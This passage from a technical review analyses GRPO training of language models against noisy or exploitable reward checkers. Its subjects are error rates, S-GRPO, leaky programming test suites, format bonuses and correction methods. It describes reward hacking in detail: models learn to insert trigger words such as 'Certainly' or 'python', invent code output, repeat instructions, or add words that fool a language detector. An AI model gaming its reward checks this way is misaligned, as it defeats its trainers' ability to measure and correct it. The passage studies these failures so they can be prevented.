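Accuracy can rise on average even though the average credit is zero, because equal pushes in opposite directions can change it by different amounts. For example, a useful habit, such as putting the final answer on its own line, might appear in 13.5 percent of responses. In the simple model with one adjustable number per behavior, raising that number by 1 brings the share to 29.8 percent, and lowering it by 1 brings the share to 5.4 percent. The average of the two is 17.6 percent, which is higher than the starting share. For a habit that starts at 86.5 percent, the same pushes would lower the share on average. This may partly explain why a few runs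 improve greatly while others barely change, but nobody has tested it.

The best runs are weaker evidence than the means, because picking the run with the highest score uses the correct answers, which random rewards are supposed to exclude.

### When a surface feature changes the odds

Suppose a checker accepts responses with a certain opening phrase more often than equally good responses without it. The push toward one behavior over another depends only on their acceptance rates, so training reinforces the phrase as it would a better method. If the checker accepts 60 percent of responses with the phrase and 40 percent of those without it, the phrase becomes more likely on average at every group size.

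Larger groups make the push toward the phrase more reliable, as the earlier table for these rates shows. Sampling more responses reduces the noise but doesn't correct the checker's bias.

### How error rates rescale the signal

Let FP be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and FN the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a share c of the model's responses is truly correct, the checker accepts a share

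p = c × (1 − FN) + (1 − c) × FP = FP + J × c, where J = 1 − FP − FN

If the errors are random, FP and FN stay fixed as the model changes, so ∇p equals J × ∇c. Without the standard-deviation division, the expected update is therefore

((G − 1)/G) × J × ∇c

A checker that accepts 20 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones has J = 0.7, so training moves in the right direction at 70 percent of the usual strength. At J = 0, the checker's marks are no better than coin flips. If the checker accepts 60 percent of wrong responses and rejects 50 percent of correct ones, J is −0.1 and training makes correct answers rarer.

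*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the version with the division. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/√(p(1 − p)). The table gives this gap for a perfect checker and for two checkers with J = 0.7.

| Truly correct responses | Perfect checker | FP = 30%, FN = 0 | FP = 0, FN = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.48 | 3.81 |
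| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 3.81 | 1.48 |

False positives do the most harm on hard prompts, and false negatives do the most harm on easy ones. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the checker. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi list the final scores at J = 0.3 as 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 percent with clean rewards. False positives lowered the score more, which matches the table's prediction for a task the model usually fails.

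In the paper's idealized model, which assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They can still slow learning a lot. If t is the training time, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² when there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t when there are some. Real runs stop early, which is why the noisy runs above ended below the clean one.

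Small groups have another problem that J does not capture. On a prompt where 5 percent of responses are correct, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no correct response and would normally produce no update. If FP is 30 percent, nearly all of these groups receive mixed rewards, so 62 percent of all groups update the model by comparing wrong responses only with each other. These updates cancel on average, but they add noise.

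This may explain a puzzling pair of results in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that flipping every mark in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10 percent of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although J is higher (0.8 against 0.7). A silent group stays silent when all its marks are flipped, but flipping individual marks at a 10 percent rate turns 57 percent of all-correct groups of eight into mixed ones. If only one mark in such a group flips, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

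Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

### Which groups a wrong mark distorts most

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, calculate how much one wrong mark changes the GRPO advantages across a group by summing the absolute differences between the advantages with and without the error. The values below follow from their formula for a group of eight in which one response was wrongly accepted.

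| Accepted responses, including the false one | Total change in advantages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 |
| 2 | 4.22 |
| 4 | 3.55 |
| 7 | 4.22 |
| 8 | 5.29 |

The damage is greatest at the ends. A group whose only accepted response is a false positive should have been silent, so its entire update is an error. (The paper gives 3.32 for the balanced group and a 60 percent difference, but its own formula gives 3.55 and 49 percent.)

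Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each mark is wrong with a fixed probability e and gives less weight to lopsided groups. It first estimates the true success rate as t = (k/G − e)/(1 − 2e), limited to the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − 2e) × √(t(1 − t)) / √((k/G)(1 − k/G))

For e = 0.1, a group of eight with four accepted responses gets a weight of 0.80, and one with a single accepted response gets 0.42. For e = 0.15, those weights become 0.70 and 0. When the model solves a prompt 5 percent of the time, setting e to 0.15 discards 83 percent of the mixed groups. S-GRPO therefore downweights or discards many of the rare successes that focal weighting and HA-DW are meant to protect. Whether that is wise depends on how often a lone success is genuine, which can't be determined from the marks alone.

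With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, S-GRPO averaged 56.0 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for GRPO and a published 53.5 for Dr. GRPO. Shen and colleagues averaged the three best checkpoints of each of their own runs, which favors runs that fluctuate. In a separate test with 20 percent of marks flipped, S-GRPO kept improving while GRPO learned almost nothing in 100 steps, which is too few to tell whether GRPO would have learned later.

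The S-GRPO paper is mainly motivated by flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. S-GRPO does not fit this problem well because it assumes that rewards flip independently at random, whereas a flawed approach that reaches correct answers will keep reaching them.

### Trigger words

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a model can learn to exploit. The training task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so a perfect checker was available to measure accuracy. They sampled four responses per problem and trained for 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

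| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
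| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 percent. When rewarded for "Certainly", they learned to open with the word and otherwise reason mostly correctly. Once nearly every response contained it, rewards within groups no longer differed and learning stopped. When rewarded for "python", they wrote code and invented its output instead of doing the arithmetic they had been able to do before.

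The sign of J could not have predicted this collapse, because a checker that never rejects a correct answer has J = 1 − FP, which cannot fall below zero. The derivation above assumed that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Here they also depend on a word, so the model can raise FP by writing that word more often.

Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one run for each. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether responses containing it had a positive or negative average advantage under the perfect checker. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau. Among phrases with a negative advantage, common ones led to collapse and rare ones mostly faded.

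Rewarding a common phrase can do more harm than rewarding a rare one. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8 percent of responses, final accuracy was 2 percent because the model began repeating its instructions. When it was "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9 percent, final accuracy was 89 percent, although both phrases started with almost the same negative advantage. The push toward a trigger phrase grows with its share of responses, so a rare one spreads slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model learns real arithmetic, and the gap in acceptance rates between responses with and without the trigger shrinks from about 80 percentage points to 10.

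The same reasoning fits a test in which the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time. Honest responses soon succeeded more than half the time, and the models did not exploit the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so even the full-strength trigger had no effect.

A checker that makes fewer errors can also produce less accurate models. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer caused fewer checker errors than accepting them on both sides. But the models trained this way were less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided rule pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

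Even extreme false negatives did less damage. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task. OLMo instead inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

Judge models have triggers that nobody planted. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained against such a judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its responses.

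### Leaky test suites

Programming tests often accept wrong programs, and they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment. Five pairs of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with groups of eight. One run in each pair used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

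The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. On new tasks, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 points better, and the upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points. False positives stayed at about 15 percent of the rewarded responses, with no upward trend. Their share also showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

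On some prompts, the reward favored wrong code. In 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. In Zhang's audit, about half of the rewarded false positives were actually wrong. Most of the others failed the stricter tests because of defects in those tests or similar problems.

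These errors are systematic, but a wrong program helps on only one task. Updates toward 250 unrelated bugs therefore do not teach a common habit, whereas updates toward a trigger word add up across the batch because the word helps on every task. Even on the most affected task, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a correct program appears in the same group as a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage.

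The result applies to small models and short runs. A larger model might find a shortcut that works on many tasks, such as exploiting how the tests run. On new tasks with leaky tests, the stricter training was 1.6 points better for Qwen but 1.4 points worse for a DeepSeek model, so the experiment does not establish local harm.

### Bonuses in groups with equal answers

A superficial feature can also be reinforced because the developer rewards it on purpose. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a response in the requested format earns a bonus of 0.1. The table shows the GRPO advantages in three groups of eight responses, each with four in that format. In the mixed group, half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones use the format.

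| Group | Correct, formatted | Correct, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.00 | −1.00 | – | – |
| All wrong | – | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Four correct, four wrong | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

In the mixed group, format changes the advantage by 0.2. When the answers are all right or all wrong, it changes the advantage by 2.0, as much as correctness would in an evenly split group. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect there as one of 0.1, because the division cancels out the bonus's size. Without the division, format changes the advantage by 0.1 in all three groups.

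Length bonuses work the same way. If all eight answers are correct, and seven are the same length and one is ten tokens shorter, a small bonus for brevity gives the shorter one an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the bonus rewards the shortest wrong answer, and the model may learn to give up sooner.

This happens more often in small groups, because their answers are more often all right or all wrong. The effect grows as the model masters its training set, and it does not average out, because the bonus always pushes the model in the same direction. Discarding groups whose answers all score the same helps only if the program compares scores for correctness alone, without the bonus.

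Penalties for bad form raise the same issue. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models on multiple-choice medical questions, with instructions to reason inside a marked block and then answer. Some responses simply stated the answer inside the block, and others put their reasoning outside it. The total reward is

w_b × R − w_a × P_answer − w_s × P_structure

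R is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The weights w set the strength of each part. P_answer is the highest similarity score between the reasoning and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", if that score passes a threshold. P_structure is a fixed penalty for too many words before the block.

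Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning and fewer of these shortcuts, with good accuracy. They used REINFORCE with a learned baseline, so their training did not magnify the penalties within groups. Under GRPO, rewards in a group of equally correct answers would differ only because of the penalties. The similarity test could also penalize sound reasoning that ends with "We can conclude the answer is", one of the listed phrases. A model could escape the penalty by rewording its conclusion, without reasoning any better.

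### Correcting for a checker's errors

If a developer knows both error rates, the program can replace each mark R with (R − FP)/J. The corrected mark averages 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With FP at 20 percent and FN at 10 percent, an accepted response gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29.

GRPO cancels this correction if it is applied before group normalization. Subtracting the group mean removes FP, and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the correction multiplies each update by 1/J, as a higher learning rate would. The published versions therefore apply the correction after group normalization. They can recover lost training speed, but at J = 0.1 they multiply both the signal and the noise by ten.

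| Method | What it must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with both rates | FP and FN | Very noisy when J is small |
| Correction for false negatives | FN | Fails when wrong reference answers match the model's own mistakes |
| S-GRPO | One error rate for both kinds of error | Can discard rare successes |
| Alternating checkers | The true mark on some steps | The trigger remains |
| Auditing the tests | A stricter set of tests | Covers only the audited tasks |

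The false-negative rate is often the easiest to estimate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues (2025) sent about 10 percent of rejected responses to a small judge model during training. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the score rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang (2026) found that the same correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

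None of these formulas has been tested with a trigger that the model can learn to use. Egashira and colleagues tested occasional access to a perfect checker. When they used it on every tenth step, progress was mostly delayed rather than stopped at a plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

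Zhang shows that a small audit before training can find tests that accept wrong programs. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model predicted well where false positives would later occur (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

Estimating error rates from the training groups themselves is harder, because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. Xin (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight responses to one prompt, although shared difficulty may account for part of it. At that correlation, eight responses provide as much information about the checker's average error rate as 1.7 independent ones, and 64 responses provide only as much as 1.9. Sampling different prompts is therefore far more informative than sampling more responses to the same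 prompt.
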